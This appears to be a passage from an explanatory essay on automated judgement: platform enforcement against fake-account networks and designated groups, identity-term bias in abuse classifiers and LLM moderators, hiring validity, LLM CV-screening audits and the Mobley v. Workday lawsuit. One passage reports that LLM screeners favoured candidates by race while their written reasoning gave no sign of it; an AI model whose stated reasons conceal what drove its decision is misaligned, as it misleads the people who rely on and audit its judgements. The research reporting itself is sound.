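This calculation assumes that the coincidences are independent, but often they aren't. Supporters of a football club share its announcements as soon as they appear, and activists agree to post at noon. Honest people who coordinate openly can look much like one person with fifty accounts, so evidence that the accounts are fake matters as much as evidence that they act together.

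Removing a fake network can still harm real people. In July 2018 Facebook removed "Resisters", a page set up by fake accounts, and its event page for a protest against a far-right rally in Washington. Five genuine groups had joined as co-hosts, and about 2,600 people had expressed interest. The protest was real, and its organizers complained that Facebook had treated it as a foreign invention. Facebook was right about the page, but removing the event penalized the co-hosts for an association they hadn't known about.

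Facebook has also enforced the rule too slowly. In 2018 one of its data scientists, Sophie Zhang, found that hundreds of pages posing as ordinary people were boosting posts by Honduras's president, Juan Orlando Hernández. An administrator of his page was running them, and Facebook took almost a year to remove them. A rule that in theory applies regardless of who breaks it may still be enforced more slowly against a president.

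Operators adapt by using fewer fake accounts and more real people. In 2020 a Russian operation set up a news site called Peace Data and hired freelance journalists, who wrote under their own names without knowing who was paying them. A detector of fake profiles would not flag these freelancers. Groups can also coordinate harm through genuine accounts. In 2021 Facebook created a separate rule against this and applied it to part of Querdenken, a German movement against Covid restrictions. The new rule covers harm that the rule against fake accounts missed, but it requires moderators to judge whether a real movement is harmful, which the earlier rule had let them avoid.

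Meta doesn't always judge by conduct either. In April 2018 it removed pages and accounts of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm", solely because the agency controlled them. Meta had in effect put the agency on a list for its past deception. This seems sensible for an organization that exists to deceive, since waiting for violations on each new page would give it a fresh start every time.

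Meta still catches some covert campaigns early. It reported removing one in Poland and Belarus in the second half of 2025 before the campaign could build a real audience. Fake accounts in general are harder to suppress. Meta (2026) acted against 692 million of them on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, while its estimate of their share of daily users rose from about 4% to 5%. Most of these accounts probably belonged to spammers and scammers, so the figures are weak evidence about political campaigns.

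### The case for lists

The best argument for designating organizations, illustrated by the Internet Research Agency, is that a group can have a violent or deceptive purpose even if none of its posts are objectionable. A cartel's page might show its members handing out food after a flood. Each post would look charitable, but the page would also win the cartel recruits and goodwill. One of Meta's examples of material support is an appeal to send care packages to the Sinaloa Cartel. The appeal is objectionable only because of who receives the packages, so a rule that ignored the recipient would allow it.

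A list also lets moderators act quickly. Meta immediately designated the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 as a terrorist attack, so its moderators could remove celebrations of it without debating whether it qualified. Lists make decisions more consistent too, because two moderators are more likely to agree on whether a name is listed than on whether a group is dangerous. A list can also make rules more predictable for users, but Meta loses much of this advantage by keeping its list secret.

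Finally, US law makes it a crime to knowingly provide "material support", including services, to a designated foreign terrorist organization, and a Facebook account is arguably a service. When the Oversight Board took up the Taliban case, it invited comments on how this law affects Meta's rules and free expression around the world (*Public Comment Appendix for Mention of the Taliban in news reporting*). The law gives Meta a strong reason to close the accounts of listed groups, but much less reason to restrict what everyone else writes about them. A newspaper in Hyderabad that reports a Taliban announcement, for example, is providing a service to its readers rather than to the Taliban. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the US Supreme Court upheld the ban on material support partly because it leaves people free to speak about listed groups, and even in their favour, as long as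 they do so independently.

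## Abuse classifiers that react to the mention of a group

Meta wrote its old rule on "shaheed" deliberately, but a model can learn a similar rule about a word without anyone intending it. Websites use classifiers to find abusive comments, meaning ones that attack or insult someone, so the rule they want to enforce is about conduct. But in 2017, researchers at Jigsaw, a sister company of Google, found that their classifier gave a high abuse score to "I am a gay man", a sentence that only names a group and attacks nobody.

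### How a word becomes a shortcut

Suppose developers train a classifier on 10,000 comments, of which 1,000 are abusive. The word "gay" appears in 120 abusive comments and 80 harmless ones. A classifier that uses only this word will estimate the chance of abuse at 120 out of 200, or 60%, and flag "I am a gay man".

A model that also weighs other words can make the same mistake. The word appears in 12% of abusive comments and 0.9% of harmless ones, so its presence multiplies the odds of abuse by about 13.5. If the model treats each word as separate evidence, a sentence whose other words suggest only a 7% risk of abuse gets a score just above 50%.

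The word is a *shortcut*, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the rule is about. Ordinary training doesn't discourage the shortcut, because it improves overall accuracy. The model makes 80 mistakes if it flags all 200 comments with the word, and 120 if it flags none. Those 80 mistakes are under 1% of all harmless comments, but they are all of the harmless comments that mention gay people.

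These invented numbers are close to the real ones. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a Jigsaw model trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Human raters had labelled a comment "toxic" if it was rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) reports that 57.4% of the 868 comments containing the word in the published data were toxic.

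To measure the problem, Dixon and colleagues inserted about 50 identity terms into the same templates, such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]". This produced 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. They then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data. For each term over-represented in toxic comments, they added enough passages to bring the toxic share of texts containing it down to the average. They did this separately for short and long texts, because toxic comments tend to be short.

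The balancing reduced the differences between the terms' false positive rates by 29%. Adding 4,620 random passages instead made the differences slightly larger, so the improvement didn't come from the extra text alone. On ordinary comments, the original and repaired models scored almost the same (AUCs of 0.960 and 0.959), so a developer who looked only at that test would have missed both the bias and the repair.

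### Paired sentences

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, tested a similar model on pairs of sentences that differ only in the group named. It rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. They tried three repairs:

- *Blindness* replaces every identity term on a list with the same placeholder.
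- *Augmentation* adds copies of the training comments with the group swapped and the label unchanged.
- *Logit pairing* penalizes the model during training whenever a swap changes its score.

Logit pairing minimizes this quantity:

ordinary training error + λ × average |score of comment − score of swapped comment|

The scores are log-odds, and a larger λ gives more weight to scoring the pair alike. The last two columns below show the average change in predicted probability, in percentage points, when the researchers swapped the group named in harmless comments.

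| Repair | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" | "Some people are Christian" | Change, terms on the list | Change, other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 2% | 4% | 14.0 | 9.1 |
| Blindness | 61% | 61% | 16% | 0 | 9.0 |
| Augmentation | 82% | 11% | 2% | 12.7 | 8.7 |
| Logit pairing (λ = 5) | 14% | 14% | 14% | 0.2 | 7.6 |

Blindness, which replaces identity terms with a placeholder, made the model treat groups consistently, but it also made the model wrongly flag sentences about straight people, because the model had learned to associate the placeholder with abuse. Logit pairing worked much better, though mostly for terms on the developers' list, which left out "Christian" and the many other groups that nobody thinks to include.

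Treating pairs alike can make a classifier miss abuse, because some swaps change the meaning. "That's so gay" is often an insult, while "That's so straight" is not. A model trained with logit pairing missed 83 toxic comments that the original model had caught, and caught only 20 that the original had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 were toxic partly because of the group they named.

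### Dialect and biased labels

The labels for "gay" were mostly sensible, but the sample was lopsided. For African American English, a variety of English common among African Americans, the problem is the labels. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on two widely used sets of labelled tweets and estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. One classifier wrongly classified 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English typical of white users.

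That classifier was nevertheless more accurate on African American English overall, at 94.3% against 87.5%. Annotators had labelled nearly nine in ten of the African American English tweets offensive, so a model that almost always answered "offensive" usually matched their labels. The researchers who collected the tweets had started from a list of terms used in hate speech, which probably left few harmless tweets in the sample.

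Among tweets by survey participants who had stated their race, the classifier was 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, 2019) found the same kind of bias with all five Twitter datasets they tested.

Sap and colleagues also asked new annotators to rate 1,351 tweets. Without further information, annotators rated African American English tweets as potentially offensive to someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when the researchers told them the likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked them to consider the author's likely race. Some annotators may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the lower figures aren't necessarily correct. But a label that changes this much with a line of instructions is an unreliable basis for a classifier.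 *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

Balancing the data can't repair wrong labels. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou, Sap and colleagues tried several automatic repairs and found that the "debiased" models still flagged African American English disproportionately. One repair was meant to reduce the model's reliance on swear words. With that repair, the model's overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%, and the share of harmless tweets mentioning a minority that it wrongly flagged rose from 10.2% to 14.0%.

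Changing the labels worked better. Zhou and colleagues used the language model GPT-3 to translate tweets labelled toxic from African American English into white-aligned English. If a classifier labelled the translation harmless, they relabelled the original to match. This reduced the bias, but translation can also remove a real insult. The researchers offered the method only as a proof of concept.

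### When the group belongs to the rule

A ban on hate speech usually mentions groups, while a ban on rudeness need not. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it. Under this definition, "I hate immigrants" is hateful and "Death to all capitalists" is not, though it is also abusive. Like Meta's ban on glorification, such a ban is about conduct, but the target's status helps determine whether a sentence breaks it.

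An auditor who sees a verdict change with the group named therefore can't yet tell whether the model has made a mistake. It depends on the swap:

| Original | Swapped | Should a hate-speech verdict change? |
|---|---|---|
| "I love immigrants" | "I love Muslims" | No, neither is an attack |
| "I hate immigrants" | "I hate women" | No, both groups are protected |
| "I hate immigrants" | "I hate capitalists" | Yes, the rule doesn't protect capitalists |
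| "That's so gay" | "That's so straight" | Probably, since only "gay" is a common insult |

A classifier makes an error if it changes its verdict in the first or second row, where status is irrelevant, or keeps its verdict in the third, where the rule requires it to consider status. Training a model to ignore groups altogether would prevent the first error but cause the second.

HateCheck consists of 3,728 short test cases for 29 kinds of hateful and harmless sentence. Röttger and colleagues chose them partly from interviews with 21 employees of organizations that deal with online hate, and had five annotators check each case. They tested two research models based on Google's BERT, a language model that developers adapt to a task with labelled examples, and two commercial services. One of these was Perspective, Jigsaw's public tool. The table shows the share each classified correctly:

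| Kind of sentence | Example | BERT models | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred | "I hate [group]" | 89%, 91% | 99% |
| Neutral mention | "I live with two [group]" | 21%, 59% | 84% |
| Negated hate | "No [group] deserves to die" | 13%, 12% | 4% |
| Quotation that condemns hate | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful" | 27%, 33% | 16% |
| Friendly use of a slur by the group itself | (a "reclaimed" slur) | 40%, 33% | 28% |
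| Harmless swearing | "I wish someone could get me the f\*ck out of here" | 99%, 100% | 98% |

Perspective handled most neutral mentions correctly, but not sentences that used hateful words harmlessly. The models could distinguish harmless from hateful swearing, perhaps because harmless swearing was common in the training data. The second commercial service, SiftNinja, scored very well on most harmless sentences only because it flagged almost nothing, and it caught 9% of the hateful ones.

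Older detectors still treat the mention of a group as a sign of abuse. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a test on texts written by language models, Jigsaw's Perspective flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and 508 harmless ones, so 85% of the texts it flagged were harmless. One harmless text that detectors flagged began "Gay people are awesome". Jigsaw will close Perspective at the end of December 2026 because, according to its notice, *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, AI has advanced and fewer customers want a separate tool for this task. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a discussion among users of the forum software Discourse, a contributor says that customers already use general language models instead, which they can adapt to each community.

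### Models that read the policy

Traditional classifiers learn from labelled examples rather than from a written rule. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a freely available language model that takes a developer's written policy along with each post and reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. The developer can change the rule by editing the policy instead of training a new model.

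*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual way to moderate posts with a language model. The software combines an instruction, the policy and the post into one prompt. The model's output gives a probability that the post breaks the policy, and the platform acts if that probability exceeds a threshold.

Labels still matter in this approach. OpenAI trained an internal tool of the same kind by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts. OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning about every post is slow and expensive. It therefore sometimes uses small classifiers to choose which posts its internal tool examines. If such a filter flags a harmless post because it contains the word "gay", the slower model can still clear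 the post, but it never receives abuse that the filter missed.

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Turk, 2026) argues that a policy in a prompt can't fully govern what a model does. A September 2026 test in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) supports this. It ran HateCheck on four models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Their balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on hateful cases and accuracy on harmless ones, was between 95% and 97%. Perspective's balanced accuracy in 2020 works out to 69%.

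The remaining errors were uneven across groups. HateCheck includes 325 hateful sentences that exist in identical form for seven groups. Hy4 missed about 10% of those about women but an average of about 1.5% of those about the other groups, a gap of 8.3 percentage points. DeepSeek's gap was 4.4 points and GLM's was 1.6, while MiniMax missed only two sentences about women. In the original HateCheck study, one of the BERT models misclassified sentences about women twice as often as others.

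The models' explanations suggest what went wrong. Hy4 treated "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of one individual, but it called the same sentence about trans people hate speech against a group. It gave this kind of mismatched explanation for 22 of 30 sentences. The personal reading has some basis, since people often quarrel with individual women and "like you" addresses one person. The comparison shows that the model applied two standards, but not which one was right. HateCheck's label settles that only for people who accept its definition of hate speech.

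Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. Hy4's gap for women fell only to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's to 2.6, and neither change was statistically significant. DeepSeek still judged that "I really am just going to murder that woman" did not target her as a member of a protected group, although it classified the same threat as hate speech for each of the other six groups.

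The definition did change how Hy4 treated immigrants. It mentions national origin but not immigration status, and Hy4 missed 13 hateful sentences about immigrants that it had caught before, on the ground that the definition didn't list immigrants. HateCheck's designers had meant national origin to cover them. A human moderator would probably have guessed this, but Hy4's reading is defensible, and a platform could prevent these misses by adding one word to the policy.

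All four models also made the opposite error, wrongly flagging the same 24 sentences, which abuse an individual or an unprotected target, such as "You are human garbage". These sentences are abusive but not hate speech by HateCheck's definition, so the models failed to apply the rule's status condition. This might not matter to a platform that bans both kinds of abuse, but a researcher using the models to count hate speech would overcount it.

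Models from other countries also vary by group. *Rating the Raters* (2026) estimates how strict each model is, separately from how hateful each comment is, and finds that strictness depends on the group attacked. The effect was largest for Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1, from the American companies Meta and xAI. *xList-Hate* (2026) reports that different models often disagree markedly about the same post, and proposes replacing the single question "Is this hate speech?" with a checklist. Asking separately whether a post attacks anyone and whether the target is protected would at least show which of the two a model got wrong.

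Another safeguard is to make the model justify its verdict. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) required models to quote the exact policy lines they relied on, which would help a user contest a removal. But the models were asked for the quotations after the verdict, so a model could pick lines to fit a decision it had made for other reasons. DeepSeek's answer about the murder threat also shows that a model can cite the right definition and misapply it.

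### Quotation and counter-speech

People who oppose hate speech often quote it, and newer models handle these quotations much better. MiniMax correctly classified 84% of the HateCheck sentences that quote hate to condemn it, compared with Perspective's 16%. In its 27 errors, MiniMax identified the quotation but flagged the sentence anyway because it repeated a derogatory phrase. It made these errors about equally often for every group, so the quoted words caused them rather than the group named. Most of MiniMax's errors across HateCheck had a stated confidence of at least 90%, so having a human review only its low-confidence classifications would miss them.

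Judging the quality of a reply to hate speech is harder. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compared ratings by the language model OLMo 2 32B with human ratings. Agreement on whether a reply was suitable was 0.03, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A platform shouldn't use the model to decide which replies to promote, though this result doesn't mean that the model would remove them.

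### Other languages

Most of this evidence is about English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems, from a keyword list to two recent multilingual models, in eleven languages. It compared each system with an individual native speaker on how well they ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones with similar wording. The system did reliably worse than the speaker in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew with capability.

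An audit that reports only false positives can also make a system look fairest in the language it understands least. If the system flags almost nothing in Arabic, for example, it will wrongly flag almost no Arabic speakers, but it will also give them no protection from abuse. The audit therefore has to report missed abuse as well.

Tests in other languages also have gaps. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. According to the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*, OpenAI's first multilingual results for the model measured how it performs as a chatbot, not how it classifies posts under a policy.

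### When the writer's status matters

Reclaimed slurs remain difficult for newer models. In Wang and Song's test, GLM wrongly flagged 13 harmless statements about Black people, 8 of which contained reclaimed slurs. The same word can be a friend's greeting or a stranger's insult, often depending on whether the writer belongs to the group. Here the writer's status is relevant to what the writer did, as a nurse's job is relevant to whether opening a file is snooping.

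Sabadin and colleagues give an example with no slur in it. The message "Don't tell your mum about our chats" is alarming if an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old but harmless if an older sibling sends it about a surprise present, and no model can distinguish the two cases from the words alone.

A platform can also give the model information about the user who wrote the post. The example prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* includes the user's name, self-description and stated country. These details could help a model recognize a reclaimed slur, but they could also act as proxies for ethnicity, so a swap test would have to vary them as well as the groups named in the post.

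Telling a model about a writer's dialect could also backfire. Human annotators in Sap and colleagues' experiment became more lenient when told about the dialect, but *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that language models stereotyped people more when a prompt named them as dialect speakers than when it showed them using dialect. That study asked models to judge people's traits, not to moderate posts, so a platform would need to test the effect on its own classifier before adding dialect to the prompt.

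## Hiring: credentials, work samples and CV screening by language models

An employer has to predict how an applicant will do a job she hasn't started, and can use evidence of status, association or conduct. A degree, a famous former employer or ten years in the trade is a status. A referral from a current employee is an association. An hour of work on a realistic task is conduct, and it gives the employer a small sample of the work the job involves.

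### How well each criterion predicts performance

Psychologists compare hiring methods by their *validity*, the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. A validity of 0 means the scores are useless for predicting performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. At 0.4, applicants who score one standard deviation above the mean (higher than about 84% of applicants) will on average perform 0.4 standard deviations above the mean (better than about 66%).

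For years the standard figures came from a 1998 summary by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that most of them were too high. A follow-up by the same group, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), sets the old and new estimates side by side:

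| Method | What it mostly judges | 1998 | 2022 | Middle 80% of settings | Chance of above-average performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | Conduct, as the applicant describes it | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | Demonstrated knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 | 63% |
| Work sample | Conduct | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 | 61% |
| Mental ability test | A trait | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 | 60% |
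| Unstructured interview | A general impression | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 | 56% |
| Years of experience | Status | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.21 | 52% |

In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same prepared questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale. The last column gives the chance that an applicant who scores in the top half will also perform in the top half, if scores and performance both follow a bell curve. It equals ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the 2022 coefficient. Years of experience are hardly better than a coin toss, which would give 50%, and even the best single method is wrong more than a third of the time. Employers can do better by combining methods. Sackett and colleagues estimate a validity of 0.61 for a combination of six.

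The studies mostly cover people whom an employer had already hired, so the figure for experience suggests only that extra years make little difference among people who can do the job. It doesn't mean that jobs such as surgery require no training.

The methods near the top of the list are mostly specific to the job. Sackett and colleagues say this supports an old idea in their field, that employers should look for "samples" of the behaviour a job requires rather than "signs", such as personality traits, that someone might be good at it. This idea is close to a preference for conduct-based criteria over status-based ones.

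*Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* (2023), one of the replies to their work, objects that an interview is a method and can measure almost any skill or trait. An interviewer who asks "Tell me about a time when you calmed an angry customer" is asking about conduct, while one who sets brain-teasers is giving a mental ability test aloud. The objection is sound, so the high coefficient for structured interviews doesn't prove that judging conduct works better, although the results for work samples and job knowledge tests also suggest that it does.

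Sackett and colleagues did not include formal education in their list, and Schmidt and Hunter had given years of education a coefficient of only 0.10. The best evidence on referrals is *The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals* (Burks, Cowgill and colleagues, 2015), which studied nine large firms. Referred workers were about as productive as others on most measures but much less likely to quit, which made them more profitable in the two industries where the researchers could calculate profits. A referral can therefore be useful to the employer without showing that the applicant is better at the work. Referrals also favour people who already know someone at the firm.

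### Why the estimates fell

The revision concerns a form of selective labels. An employer learns how well people perform only if it hires them. If it hires only applicants who score above 80 on a test, their scores will be so similar that the test will seem to predict performance poorly, even if it distinguished them well from the applicants the employer rejected. Psychologists call this *range restriction* and correct for it by raising the estimated correlation between scores and performance.

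According to Sackett and colleagues, earlier researchers had raised the estimated correlation between test scores and job performance too much when correcting for restricted range. About 80% of the studies tested current employees, whom the employer had usually chosen by other means, so the test had not restricted the range of scores much. The researchers had nevertheless applied large corrections taken from studies of applicants.

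Oh, Le and Roth replied that range restriction can also matter among current employees. Sackett and colleagues agree, but only if the original hiring method correlated above 0.70 with the test and the employer took at most one applicant in ten, which they consider implausible for the average study. Other critics answer that leaving out the correction assumes there was no restriction, which is also implausible, especially for mental ability tests. The true figures may therefore be somewhat higher than the 2022 estimates. Correcting for restriction is unlikely to make years of experience a strong predictor, since its coefficient was low even in 1998.

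Newer data have changed some estimates again. A meta-analysis of 113 studies from this century puts mental ability tests at 0.23, perhaps because more jobs now depend on teamwork. Sackett and colleagues raised their estimate for assessment centres, where candidates spend hours on simulated management tasks, from 0.29 to 0.33.

### Biased ratings

These coefficients depend on the label, which is usually a supervisor's rating. Two supervisors who rate the same worker often disagree. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability*, which covers 132 samples, reports a correlation of 0.65 between their ratings. Researchers correct the coefficients for this noise, but the correction can't remove a bias that supervisors share. If all supervisors overrated tall people, they would agree with one another, and height would look like a valid hiring criterion.

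There is some evidence of racial bias in performance ratings, though it is old. *A Meta-Analysis of Ratee Race Effects in Performance Ratings* (Kraiger and Ford, 1985) found that supervisors on average rated workers of their own race higher, with correlations of about 0.18 for white supervisors and 0.22 for Black supervisors. At least one group of supervisors must have been partly wrong, unless the two groups were rating quite different workers. *The Relation of Job Knowledge, Job Performance, and Supervisory Ratings* found that, across 25 studies, supervisors' ratings followed measured performance more closely for Black workers than for white ones. This may be because supervisors gave white workers more credit or blame for things other than their work.

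An employer who switches from credentials to conduct will not necessarily hire a more diverse group. In Sackett and colleagues' table, white people score on average 0.67 standard deviations higher than Black people on work samples, 0.23 higher in structured interviews and 0.79 higher on mental ability tests. If half of the white applicants pass, these gaps imply that about 25% of Black applicants would pass the work samples, 41% the structured interviews and 21% the mental ability tests. These pass rates are rough because some of the gaps were measured in people other than job applicants. But leaving mental ability tests out of a combination of six selection methods lowers its validity only from 0.61 to 0.56.

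### Amazon's model and the newer audits

In 2014 Amazon began building a model to rate CVs, trained on ten years of applications, most of them from men. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), citing a 2018 Reuters report, recounts that the model learned to penalize CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon edited the model to ignore such words but could not be sure it would not penalize others, and abandoned the project. This was a clear case of a shortcut, but it is now mainly of historical interest, because employers no longer need to train a model on their own past decisions and can instead ask a general language model to score a CV against a job description.

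Researchers audit these models with pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, the school or a club membership. Economists have long tested human employers the same way. In a study published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with typically white names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points in the callback rate.

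Early tests of language models found a similar preference. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested models that convert a CV and a job description into lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are. White-associated names had a significant advantage in 85% of the tests. This is the share of tests with a gap, not the share of jobs won by white applicants, and the gap could be small in each test.

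More recent audits mostly find the opposite. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models, each on 24,024 paired postings, and reports that the bias has reversed across generations of models. Only one of the 14 favoured typically white names, and it also favoured men's names. Models that favoured typically Black names tended to favour women's names too.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that telling language models not to discriminate was enough to remove bias in simple hiring tests. When the tests included realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, always favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. The models could also infer race from a candidate's college,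 and their written reasoning gave no sign that race had played a part.

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 CVs. Black men received lower scores than equally qualified candidates, while women received higher ones. Near a typical cut-off, these differences would change the chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

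The audits agree fairly well that newer models favour women, and disagree mainly about Black men. They used different models, names and tasks. The pass rate also affects how much bias an audit can detect. If a model accepts 98% of white candidates, its acceptance rate for Black candidates can be at most two percentage points higher, so a lenient test can make a biased model look fair. An employer who wants to know how its screener behaves should therefore test it with the instructions and cut-off it uses in hiring, and repeat the test when the vendor changes the model.

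Averages can also hide large effects on a few people. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines hiring systems in which a language model first summarizes each CV. It traces the bias mainly to evaluative wording in the summaries and finds rare but consequential effects. Suppose changing the name leaves 990 of 1,000 scores the same, raises five by 20 points and lowers five by 20 points. The average difference is zero, but five people may lose an interview because of their name, and a small audit would probably include none of them.

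A screener can pass all these tests and still disadvantage a group. If it awards points for an expensive university, swapping the names will not change its scores, but applicants from poor families will score lower. A swap test shows whether a model uses the attribute the researcher changed. Measuring the effect on a whole group requires data on real applicants, and this has become a central problem in the best-known lawsuit about AI in hiring.

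### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools and that all of them rejected him. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes an application he sent at 12:55 a.m. and a rejection he received less than an hour later. His CV lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. A reader can infer his probable race, sex and age from that line.

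The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024. Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024) explains that one man's experience could not show a broad disparity caused by a specific practice. A rough calculation supports the court. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If each of Mobley's applications had the same chance of an offer, the probability of 100 rejections in a row would be about 1 in 2,700. But if he was applying for jobs where only 2% of applicants succeed, it would be 13%.

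In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let part of an amended complaint against Workday proceed. Workday had argued that it only sells software. Lin held that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated the screening to it. She gave the hypothetical example of a vendor whose tool secretly rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers would not know, so they could not be liable for intentional discrimination, and under Workday's argument the vendor would not be liable either. She dismissed the claim that Workday itself had discriminated intentionally because the complaint lacked specific facts.

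That leaves *disparate impact*, the American counterpart of the indirect discrimination in the Dutch student-grant case. According to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), plaintiffs must show that a specific practice caused a significant disparity. A defendant can still answer a race or sex claim by showing that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business, and an age claim by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Evidence that a screener predicts job performance would therefore make it easier to defend, even if it favours one group.

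In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. The standard at this stage is lenient, but courts later take "a more exacting look" at whether the members' situations are similar enough for a joint case (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2025).

In March 2026 Judge Lin confirmed that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite, so the age claim against Workday could still fail on appeal. In July Judge Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's docket page for *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

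In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to sue on behalf of nationwide classes of applicants. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that they allege Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces and so reproduces their biases, much as Amazon's model did. Workday denies this and says its tools assess qualifications.

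On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked the court to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out its arguments. The case concerns three features, which compare a CV with a job posting, rate how well an application fits, or find past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built these features, and each employer decides whether to switch them on. Workday says there is no evidence that the features scored most of the 15,000 people. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert had no data on age and gave no opinion on causation.

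Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used one of the features and from nearly 500 that did not. This is a weak argument, because most applications end in rejection or silence, and a tool could lower older applicants' chances from 8% to 4% without producing any new kind of outcome. The missing analysis of age is a more serious problem, because the plaintiffs need to compare the scores or rejection rates of older and younger people who applied for similar jobs. They could estimate ages from graduation years where birth dates are missing. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. It has not yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

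### Learning a skill or writing it down

Suppose a screener adds 10 points for each relevant skill listed on a CV and passes candidates who score at least 70. A candidate with six of the skills scores 60. She can reach 70 by learning a seventh skill, which takes three months, or by listing one she doesn't have, which takes ten seconds.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016) gave this problem its name in *Strategic Classification*. They treat it as a game with two moves. The designer publishes a rule for classifying people. Each person then looks at the rule and changes her features from *x* to whatever *y* gives her the most of

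benefit of the result for *y* − cost of changing *x* into *y*

*Strategic classification* means choosing a rule that will still classify people correctly after they have responded to it in this way.

Suppose the candidate values passing at 100 points, and subtracts 60 for learning the skill or 1 for writing it down without learning it. Learning leaves her with 40 points and lying with 99. If the employer catches half of all liars, lying leaves her with 50 − 1 = 49 points on average, which is still better than learning. The employer has to catch more than 59% of liars before learning is the better choice, assuming that a liar loses nothing except this job.

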